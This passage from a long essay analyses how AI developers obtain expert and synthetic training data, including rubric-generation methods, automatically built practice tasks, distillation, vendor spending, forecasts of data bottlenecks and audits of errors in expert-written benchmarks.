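Dhole and Agichtein address this by showing the model the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. This raises the rank correlation between scores under the model's rubrics and scores under the physicians' from 0.43 to 0.55. With 20 randomly chosen examples it is 0.47, so the model learns more than the format from the similar ones. A larger model would be much less likely to confuse the signs. The method extends experts' work to more questions, but only in a field where they have already written many rubrics.

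*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find flaws in a rubric automatically by having one model write a response that meets every criterion but is still bad. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, the model could write that Paris is the capital of France and is in Asia. A judge confirms that the defect is real. A repair model then revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other criteria still work. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

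They tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Rubrics that a model wrote in one go ranked 70.1 percent of pairs correctly, and rubrics that had been through the attacks ranked 77.1 percent, which removes almost a quarter of the errors. When the model only imagined attacks without writing out the responses, accuracy was 71.7 percent. Having a concrete bad answer to look at evidently helps a model, as it does a banker.

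The method automates some of the work that developers most need people for. But the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, serves as attacker, quality judge and repairer. If it lacks the knowledge that a certain discount rate is absurd, it can't plant that mistake or recognize it as a defect. The attacks find criteria that the model had the knowledge to write but omitted, and are much less likely to find criteria that depend on knowledge it lacks.

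Models can struggle to judge a finished rubric by reading it. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, took rubrics from public benchmarks and had a model add one plausible but harmful criterion to each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was then asked to pick the better of the original and altered versions. On rubrics from HealthBench it was right only 15 percent of the time, so it usually chose the version with the harmful criterion. When it instead compared responses written to satisfy each version, it was right 76 percent of the time.

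Their system therefore tests every proposed criterion on two pairs of responses. For the first pair, it writes a good response that meets the criterion, then edits a copy so that it no longer does. For the second, it writes a good response that ignores the criterion, then edits a copy to meet it. The system keeps the criterion only if the version that meets it is better in both pairs. The second pair matters because deleting something from a response often leaves a gap, which makes almost any criterion look necessary.

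### Tasks

A practice task needs files, software and a grader that all fit together, so it is harder to generate than a rubric. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, built a pipeline for everyday computer chores such as reading email, searching a knowledge base and updating a helpdesk ticket. Claude Opus 4.6 carries out each stage:

1. **Propose.** Agents draft instructions after browsing existing material, including a public library of skills for AI assistants and the tasks from another benchmark. When the researchers asked the model to invent tasks from nothing, it tended to produce impossible or unoriginal ones.
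2. **Prune.** Agents pick the best and most varied drafts and discard the others.
3. **Build.** For each draft, an agent creates the mock websites, files and tools that the task needs, and a script that checks whether a model has completed it.
4. **Test.** A different model, MiniMax-M2.5, attempts the task.
5. **Repair.** An agent reads the record of the attempt and the score. If the instruction is ambiguous or the software is broken, it fixes the fault and repeats the test until the task passes every check.

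Suppose the task is to close the tickets of all customers who received refunds, and the script expects six closed tickets. The test model closes seven because it includes a customer who got a partial refund. The agent can then add a sentence on whether partial refunds count. People at data vendors do the same kind of repair by hand.

On average, a task took 16 minutes and cost $4.36. In January, developers were paying $200 to $2,000 per task, about 46 to 460 times as much. The two aren't the same product, though, since writing a task about helpdesk tickets doesn't require an expert such as an investment banker.

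Yu, Peng and colleagues trained an open model with 30 billion weights to imitate 892 successful runs by MiniMax-M2.5, then used reinforcement learning on 343 of the generated tasks, which cost about $1,500 in total to make. The table gives results on ClawEval, a separate benchmark of similar chores, where each model tries every task three times.

| Model | Succeeds every time | Succeeds at least once |
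|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 39.8% |
| After imitation | 21.7% | 52.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 31.7% | 55.9% |

Reinforcement learning on the generated tasks mostly made the model reliable at chores it could already do some of the time. That is valuable in an office assistant, but a smaller achievement than teaching the model new skills.

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing command-line tasks and rewrites them to suit the model in training. The system measures how often the model passes a task, then decides whether to make it harder, easier or merely different. It aims for a pass rate of 50 percent, where Bay and Yearick's formula gives the largest updates. A model rewrites the instruction, files, solution and tests together, and the system keeps the new task only if the solution passes the tests.

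The system had to build about 200 tasks to get 100 that passed. Training a 35-billion-weight model on those 100 raised its score on one set of command-line tasks from 40.0 to 49.2 percent. Simpler ways of rewriting the tasks raised it to between 43.2 and 46.8 percent, so most of the gain came from having more working tasks rather than from choosing their difficulty well. Even at Mechanize's assumed $15 per million tokens, writing the tasks would have cost under 50 cents each, not counting the computing for the tests.

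When a model writes both the solution to a task and the tests for it, passing the tests shows only that the two agree. If the model misunderstands a tax rule, for example, it may write a wrong solution and tests that accept it. An accountant who solved the task without seeing the model's solution would expose the mistake, whereas another copy of the model might repeat it.

Research reports are closer to professional work because a script can't check most of what makes them good. *QUEST* (2026) describes models trained for this work on entirely synthetic tasks, with criteria arranged in a tree. Across eight benchmarks, the largest model did better overall than other recent open-weight agents and approached or beat closed ones. But research of this kind involves far more facts that a grader can look up and citations it can follow than advice on whether to settle a lawsuit does.

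These results are better evidence about catching up with the best models than about leading. Claude Opus 4.6, which built the tasks in *OpenForge RL*, succeeds on every attempt at 70.8 percent of ClawEval tasks, more than twice the share for the model trained on the tasks it built. The developer of the best model has no better model to write its tasks, but it may not always need one, because setting a test can be easier than passing it. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on training data, gives the example of software bugs, which are usually easier to test for than to fix. For a legal memo, though, much of the expertise is knowing what to test for.

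### What developers and vendors do

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already rely heavily on generated tasks. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) finds that synthetic data is central to reinforcement learning for agents in the technical reports on Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2. But the developers haven't released the data or explained in detail how they made it, so outsiders can't tell what share of the tasks began with a person's example or how many an expert checked.

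DeepSeek has become more selective about model-written text in pretraining. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which trained on 45 trillion tokens, the company filtered out low-quality machine translations and the output of weaker models. It regards such text as hidden duplication, because it mostly rewords information available elsewhere, and thinks it may do harm over a long training run. DeepSeek also brought in more specialists to help define good data. One well-chosen criterion can affect which of many billions of words the model is trained on, even though the specialist writes none of them.

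Data vendors also use models heavily. Foody wrote in November that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. That comparison leaves out the experts, whom Mercor pays as contractors, so it doesn't show that models are replacing them.

Mercor's other figures put a rough limit on its inference spending. At the June rate, the company pays experts at least $1.2 billion a year and keeps at most $800 million. If all of that $800 million went to salaries and inference, in the ratio Foody gives, inference would come to $600 million. So unless Mercor is running at a loss, it spends at most half as much on models as on experts, and probably much less, since it has other costs. Foody says the spending makes Mercor's own team better at their jobs. This is consistent with models helping to recruit, manage and check experts, but it doesn't show how much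 expert work they replace.

### Borrowing another developer's purchases

A developer that trains on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation, gets some of the benefit of the expert data that the rival bought. If Anthropic pays lawyers to improve Claude's work on leases, another company can ask Claude about thousands of leases and train on the answers. Distillation spares some developers from paying for expert work, but the first developer to reach a skill still needs just as much of it.

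Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much distillation can help a company with little computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computing needed for a broad set of skills several-fold, and for a narrow set by far more. Distillation probably isn't enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

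Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and they would cost $60,000 at $15 per million. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. At the same price, those would cost $1.5 million, about as much as 750 to 7,500 tasks from a vendor.

But a distilled model is usually worse than the model it learned from, especially when it is much smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics competition. Among models trained on its outputs, one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, one with 7 billion scored 55.5 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do better on well-known benchmarks than on other work. A developer can keep its best model private, and a rival that wants strong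 reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

Chinese developers' spending suggests that they know this. They can distill American models at a small fraction of the cost of expert data, yet Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. Either distillation leaves out something they want, or they don't want to depend on access that a rival can cut off.

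Distillation makes expert data less attractive for the leading developer to buy. Exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times the ordinary price, but are worth less if competitors can get much of the benefit by training on the finished model's answers. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that only models a company keeps to itself can give it a lasting advantage. If that's right, a leader may buy less expert data than would be best for overall progress, since its rivals get part of the benefit for free.

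The same essay goes too far in claiming that language models show no notable signs of generalizing beyond the tasks they train on, and that missing data therefore explains every gap in their abilities. Training on code has improved models at mathematics, and a model that helps prove a new theorem isn't repeating an answer from its training data. It is more plausible that missing data explains some gaps. Scientific papers are plentiful, for example, but hardly anyone publishes the failed experiments and discussions behind them, and a model can't easily generate a reliable record of what happened in a laboratory.

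### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how well this training carries over to paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

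Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Astra, for example, scored 97.6 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath and about 21 percent on freelance projects. In 2025, when both tests were new, the best scores were about 5 and 2.5 percent. The gap between the best scores has since grown from under 3 percentage points to 56.

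A growing gap may still close. If models improve steadily at everything and one test is harder, the gap between the scores first widens, then closes as models run out of unsolved problems on the easier test. This could happen even if both tests had perfect automatic graders. The freelance score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so models are improving at open-ended work, and the gap could be a delay of a year or two. Each test has scores from only two dates, which is too few to distinguish a delay from a permanent difference.

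The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent also doesn't show that developers can manage without experts, because it came while they were spending billions of dollars on expert data. But that data can't explain all the differences in performance. Anthropic probably trains both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on much of the same purchased material, yet Fable matches professionals on about twice as many projects, possibly because a stronger model learns more from each expert task. If so, the same purchases would become more valuable as models improve, and developers could have good reason to buy more expert tasks even as synthetic ones get better.

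## Forecasts that turn on the supply of expert data

Several forecasts of AI progress depend on how long models will need people to show them how to do each job. The forecasters mostly agree that today's models need a great deal of human data, but they disagree about how much this will matter once AI does most AI research.

### Coverage and spending

willdepue expects the collection of data to set the pace at which AI automates the economy. The argument has four premises:

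1. Models improve smoothly when developers increase model size and training data together.
2. The free data is running out. Only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text exist, and hard tasks for reinforcement learning are getting scarce too.
3. With enough data, today's methods can already automate most knowledge work.
4. Much of the necessary data is private or was never written down, such as the unofficial routine for getting an insurance claim approved.

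If all four are true, the main limit is coverage, meaning the range of jobs and situations in the training data. willdepue concedes that someone may find a way to learn from much less data, but argues that no method can learn from information nobody has recorded.

That is true of the insurance routine, but new employees don't know the routine either and learn it from colleagues. A commenter on the post suggests that models could do the same, learning inside each company without sending anything back to the developer. Models would still need the missing information, but developers wouldn't have to buy it.

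willdepue's forecast of more than $100 billion a year in data spending by 2030 implies growth of about 94 percent a year from today's $7 billion. It isn't an extreme forecast by the industry's standards. Beren Millidge thought it plausible that spending on data was growing three- to fourfold a year, along with spending on computing, and threefold growth would bring it to $567 billion.

The $100 billion forecast could come true simply because AI budgets grow, with data no scarcer than it is today, so reaching that figure wouldn't show that data had become the main constraint. willdepue writes that developers should invest equally in data and computing, but then expects trillions of dollars for computing and hundreds of billions for data, a ratio of about ten to one. On the earlier estimates, Anthropic's planned spending on RL environments was already 6 to 11 percent of its computing expense.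 A rise in data's share of AI budgets would be better evidence of scarcity.

Vendors' bills also don't cover the data that developers make themselves. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that generating data uses around 20 percent of developers' compute, which would be worth billions of dollars at each large company.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* is more optimistic about data and predicts that synthetic text, images and other media will make up for any shortage. But that forecast is about the volume of data needed for very large training runs. Developers could have plenty of tokens and still lack good records of how people settle difficult claims.

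### Why models need so many examples

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tries to explain this demand in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He argues that reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, so experts have to supply enough examples in each new field to make success possible, and one skill can take hundreds of experts. His examples include Mercor's listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files.

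People have much better sample efficiency than AI models, meaning they need less data to reach a given level of skill. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens, 225,000 times as many. Counting sights and sounds might raise the human total to about 100 billion tokens and shrink the gap to 450-fold. Patel gives this sensory data little weight because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

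One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for humans. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, far too small to store a frontier model's terabytes of weights. Evolution also can't explain why a pretrained model still needs so much help with each new skill, when an educated adult can learn another programming language without 100 professors.

Larger models do learn more from each token, so perhaps developers could solve the problem by building one as large as a brain. Patel tests this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

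L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss and E is its floor, as in the formula from the self-play pretraining experiment. N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of training tokens, A and B are constants, and the fitted exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. When a developer divides it in the best way, a slightly larger model with slightly less data gives no improvement, and neither does the reverse. This happens when

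a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The model-size term is then b/a, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no model-size term at all, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. The amount of data needed would be

1.82^(−1/0.28) = 0.12 times the original amount

So even an infinitely large model would need about an eighth of the data. Patel puts frontier models at about 5 trillion weights and the brain at 100 trillion synapses, so a more realistic increase is twentyfold. A model that size would need between a fifth and a quarter of the data, which is still tens of thousands of times what a person hears and reads.

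Patel adds that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, but they could change its size a great deal. If both exponents were 0.1, an infinite model would need only a thousandth of the data. The formula also predicts loss on pretraining text, which is a poor guide to how many leases a model must be trained on before it can advise a tenant. Most importantly, the formula describes only one way of learning, so it is good evidence that larger versions of today's models won't learn as people do, but it doesn't show what a different method could achieve.

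Patel's argument leaves room for AI to be profitable even if it learns inefficiently. Suppose it costs $50 million in expert work and computing to teach a model a skill. The training costs 50 cents per use if customers use the skill 100 million times, but $5,000 per use if they use it only 10,000 times, and then hiring a person is probably cheaper. Developers can therefore afford to train models on common tasks one by one, but not on the unusual problems that come up every day in many jobs. Patel thinks developers plan to handle those problems by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers find a better way for models to learn.

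### When AI does the research

The research group Forethought examined that plan in September. Its *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of shortage. For a model that prepares tax returns, a shortage of *quantity* means too few returns of the kind it already has. A shortage of *quality* means better accountants should have prepared the returns. A shortage of *coverage* means the data leaves out something the model will have to do, such as answering an audit.

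Forethought then asks how much each would matter in three phases of AI progress:

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI learns to match human AI researchers | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already reduces them too | May require examples of most parts of research work |
| AI research speeds itself up | Little effect | Harder to improve beyond the best human work | Human writing about older methods becomes less useful |
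| AI learns the economy's other jobs | Not a main concern | Not a main concern | Developers lack data on most jobs at first |

The confident title refers to the second phase, in which AI improves AI software inside a data center and each advance helps produce the next. Forethought accepts that data could significantly delay the first phase, when developers are buying expert data, as they are now. Expert data could therefore be a high-return input today even if Forethought's argument is right.

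In the second phase, developers reach what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, which is roughly the best data that anyone can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Filtering out bad web pages and hiring investment bankers to build spreadsheets, as OpenAI reportedly did in Project Mercury, both raise average data quality towards the ceiling, but neither can raise it far above. To get far above the ceiling, AI has to produce better work than its examples, perhaps by thinking about a problem for much longer and then training on the result. It can also set harder tasks than people have solved, as long as it can check the answers.

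Data in some fields is already close to the ceiling, and Forethought thinks the effect may be small if progress in those fields hasn't slowed. Mathematics fits this well because models have continued to prove new results, but proofs are unusually easy to check.

Forethought's other concern is a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A design that an AI invents next year would have no such material. The AI could write its own, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text.

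Whether a shortage of human data stops AI progress from accelerating depends on whether the delays it causes grow with each doubling of AI's research ability. Suppose that with enough data the first doubling would take 12 months and each later one two thirds as long as the one before, so the first three would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If the shortage makes every doubling take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress is slower but still accelerates. If the effect compounds, multiplying the times by 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375, each doubling takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates.

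Forethought expects the handicap to stay about the same, since every new design arrives without a library. This is persuasive for the paradigm tax, which better learning methods could eventually remove, but less so for data quality, because work may get harder to check the further it goes beyond what people understand. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of this phase, but it bases this on judgment rather than calculation.

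### Whether AI will find a better way to learn

Forethought's optimism about the last phase depends on AI researchers finding learning methods at least as sample-efficient as people. Human brains prove that such methods are possible. Forethought also points out that learning methods carry over to new subjects much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games. The transformer was built for text and is now used for images, sound and robot control.

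These examples show that a method can work in a new subject, but not that it will need little data there. AlphaZero could generate as many training games as it needed because a program can apply the rules of chess and Go perfectly. A method that learns from a few examples has to make strong assumptions about everything it hasn't seen, and assumptions that work for code may fail for negotiations. Forethought's best answer to this is the human brain, which evolved for life on the savanna but can still learn string theory.

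Past progress is less encouraging. Forethought is unsure how much more sample-efficient language model training has become. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most past gains may have come from better data. If so, they are weak evidence that automated researchers will soon make a breakthrough in algorithms.

Those researchers would also have to do the kind of work that today's models do worst, because a new way of learning has few examples to imitate. But sample efficiency is easy to measure. A program can train two small models on the same limited data and compare their test scores. An AI researcher could therefore practise on this problem with a fairly reliable score, although each attempt would use computing power and a method that wins at small scale may fail at large scale.

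In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) objects instead that for most jobs the relevant data doesn't exist in any form a model can use, so even a thousandfold gain in efficiency wouldn't help. The internet is full of business advice but has "no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of startup funding). Simulations can't fill the gap, because a simulated market contains only its designers' guesses about what buyers want.

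Reed also doubts that a laboratory cut off from the world could tell a good learning method from one that merely does well on its tests. Even in coding, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-Bench benchmark.

This is a strong case against learning every job inside a data center, but Forethought instead suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, giving AI about 300 years of experience in each job. At Mercor's average rate, 1,000 people working full time for four months would cost about $62 million, so recording 1,000 occupations would cost about $62 billion. Developers might pay much less, since these people would be doing their normal jobs anyway. But even on Forethought's view, demand for human data could be enormous just after AI had supposedly stopped depending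 on it.

Employers may refuse to share their data. Forethought recognizes that many companies regard this data as their main advantage, but expects developers to offer them very high prices or a model that no competitor can use. It guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year.

Reed told Transformer that collection alone would take longer than this suggests. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt to use them would fail, and they would have to try again. Reed expects such delays to add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for frontier developers, gave a current example. Building tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions requires experts in attacking AI systems, and there are "only so many top red teamers in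 the world". McIntyre sells these environments, but his example is more specific than most claims of scarcity.

AI research will therefore plausibly achieve human-level sample efficiency eventually, but the evidence that this will happen within a year or so of automated research is much weaker.

### Forecasts of automated research in 2027

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

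*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) does not model data separately and implicitly assumes that it improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thought a model that included data would give somewhat later dates. Partly for this reason, and partly to allow for unknown mistakes, he moved his median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, named data efficiency as one of two limitations of current AI that seemed especially plausible.

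The November update keeps that model and adds several simpler projections, including one of how much of Anthropic's research AI can do. Extending such a trend assumes that its causes will continue, including any growth in purchases of expert data.

The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of a study of Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes tune", 凤凰网, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025, a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed, which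 Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI.

Purchased data could also explain the acceleration, because vendors' sales were rising fast in the same period. METR considered changes in data, hiring, algorithms and computing. It concluded that faster growth in computing couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research and how much from experts writing more tasks. Most tests in the combined score also have clear goals and checkable answers, so the score may overstate progress on work that lacks them.

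*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of tasks that AI can finish with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times the real figure at Google. One would expect this gap if models learn mostly what their training covers, but messy instructions and missing context could also cause it.

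*Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, an earlier critique of *AI 2027*, predicted that a lack of data on months-long projects would delay a superhuman coder by years or perhaps decades. METR's benchmark scores show no such stall, but Naam's figures do not rule one out for longer work.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, agree that human data is running out but don't expect this to limit AI. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that when people judge a model's actions before seeing the results, the model can't discover strategies that those people fail to appreciate. They want models to learn from the consequences of their actions instead. For example, a health assistant could learn from users' heart rates and sleep, and a language tutor from exam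 results.

Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more while working with a proof checker.

Outside mathematics, consequences can be slow to appear, and expert judgment is valuable partly because it predicts them. A badly drafted clause in a ten-year lease may do no harm until the ninth year, but a lawyer can spot it in an afternoon. Signals such as exam results can also mislead, since a tutor can raise them by teaching to the test. Silver and Sutton suggest using a little user feedback to adjust which signals the model pursues, which would reduce the role of human judgment without eliminating it.

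In *Sweatshop data is over*, Mechanize's Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) draw a different lesson from DeepMind's games. They note that AlphaGo Zero used more computing power than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and code. AlphaGo Zero could learn only about the environment DeepMind gave it. If the same is true of AI trained to do office work, someone still has to build simulated offices for that training, which is Mechanize's business.

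Both researchers have since founded companies around their idea. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Such funding reflects investors' confidence in the idea and doesn't show that it works. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton and Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far too complex for any simulator. Sutton's view of synthetic data is closer to Reed's than to Forethought's.

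The most direct recent result comes from another company, Induction Labs. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a model trained on experience it had found itself beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work that the developers had kept out of training. This is impressive, but GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's best model, and the two companies' models differ in much more than their training data. A command line also responds to every action immediately, which makes it one of the easiest places to learn from experience.

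### Evidence that could separate the forecasts

Measuring transfer between fields would be most informative. A developer could train one model on expert tasks in 10 professions and another on tasks in 50, then test both in a profession that neither was trained on. If Patel is right, both would still need extensive training there. A reply to Beren Millidge's post proposes instead that models with broad enough training reach a kind of "escape velocity" and need less and less help with each new skill. The right test of Forethought's claim is how many examples a new learning method needs in a field that its inventors never used to develop it.

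It would also help if developers measured the cost of each additional field in expert hours, so that vendors' margins didn't distort it. Suppose the first profession costs $50 million to cover. If each later one costs the same, 1,000 professions cost $50 billion. If the cost of each new profession falls by 20 percent every time the number covered doubles, all 1,000 cost about $8 billion, and the last costs about $5 million. The reply to Millidge predicts savings like these because AI is starting to automate finding missing skills and building tasks to teach them. willdepue expects the remaining data to become more obscure and more valuable, which would raise the cost.

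Researchers could also test what drives the recent acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating data's contribution to software progress and randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams. More simply, Anthropic could check its own records to see whether its models improved faster in fields where it had bought more expert tasks. If they improved just as fast where it had bought fewer, the AI Futures Project would have much better grounds for leaving data out of its model.

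## Errors and fraud in expert-made data

Many purchased expert tasks probably contain errors, but these forecasts mostly count tasks as if all of them were correct. When specialists rechecked several well-known tests of expert knowledge, they often found faults in a third or more of the questions, even though other specialists had written or reviewed them.

An expert's work can go wrong in four ways. Suppose a developer pays lawyers to mark the risky clauses in thousands of leases.

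- A *random slip* happens when a lawyer who knows a clause is risky clicks "safe" by accident.
- *Honest disagreement* arises when two careful lawyers differ over whether a court would enforce a clause.
- *Systematic bias* pushes many answers in the same direction. If most of the lawyers have only ever worked for landlords, they may pass clauses that a tenant's lawyer would flag.
- *Fraud* means that the buyer isn't getting what it paid for. The "lawyer" may have no law degree, may be using someone else's account, or may be pasting in a chatbot's answers.

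### Agreement beyond chance

The usual way to look for errors is to give two people the same items and count how often they agree. But if most clauses are safe, two people who barely read them will still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two lawyers each flag 10 clauses out of 100 and only five are the same, they agree on 90 clauses: the five both flag and the 85 both pass. Two people who each flagged 10 at random would agree on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. So κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

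InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 73 percent of their choices between two outputs. They would have agreed on 50 percent by chance, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.46. Mistakes and honest disagreement can both lower κ, and people who share a bias can have a high κ even when they are wrong.

### What slips and bias cost

Random slips make data less informative, so a developer needs more of it. Suppose lawyers prefer a memo that opens with a summary 60 percent of the time, and slips flip a fraction e of their recorded choices. The preference then shows up in the data as

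0.6 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × e = 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 2e)

Slips at rate e multiply the lead over 50 percent by 1 − 2e. The statistical noise in n comparisons stays at about 0.5/√n, so the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons to see the preference equally clearly. That is 1.6 times as many if e is 10 percent, 6.3 times at 30 percent and 25 times at 40 percent. The developer would need 100 comparisons to put the lead at two standard errors without slips, and 625 with 30 percent slips.

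When both answers are equally common and people slip independently at rate e, κ equals (1 − 2e)², so a developer needs 1/κ times as much data as with error-free answers. InstructGPT's κ of 0.46 would correspond to a slip rate of 16 percent and a little over twice as much data. This estimate treats every disagreement as a slip, but some were surely differences in taste.

Asking three people and taking the majority answer reduces slips, but it is often a poor use of a training budget. If each person is wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4 percent of the time. The developer then needs 1.6 times as many items as it would without slips, and because each item takes three judgments, 4.8 times as many judgments. With one judgment per item, it needs only 2.8 times as many judgments. Voting makes more sense for test questions, where each answer has to be right.

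More data reduces random noise but not bias. Suppose lawyers favor long memos for no good reason, which adds 5 percentage points to the share of comparisons that long memos win. Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 cuts the noise in that share from about 5 points to half a point, but the bias is still 5 points.

Voting can fail for the same reason. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), groups of three students labeled the opinions in restaurant reviews. Two students misread the instructions and marked a topic "neutral" whenever a sentence didn't mention it, instead of leaving it blank. If those two had worked on the same sentences, they would have outvoted a third student who got it right.

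### Audits of expert-made tests

Vendors' data is private, so the best public evidence on quality comes from tests that experts wrote or vetted. One of the most widely used is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions collected from subject specialists.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. Using its own research tools and a team of experts, it found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29 percent (± 3.7 points) of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asks how soon a single-dose ampule must be used after opening in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the rules as requiring immediate use.

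Phan and colleagues responded by checking biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent. The figure rose to 25 percent if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, which suggests that much of the gap between the two audits comes from how many experts have to object. The original reviewers didn't have to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

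A team at Alibaba later reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They passed only 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. These counts make the exam look worse than it is, because many revisions affected only the worked explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score. After the corrections, seven models gained 8 to 12 points on the full test and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The ratio of those gains suggests that about a quarter of the questions had such changes.

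Newer audits in other fields have found similar or higher error rates. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had physicists recheck six tests, including CMT-Benchmark, a condensed matter theory test written by expert researchers, and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the corrections to FrontierMath. OpenAI hired software engineers to audit two coding tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the audit of SWE-bench Verified, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

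| Test | Questions examined | Found faulty | Share of whole test |
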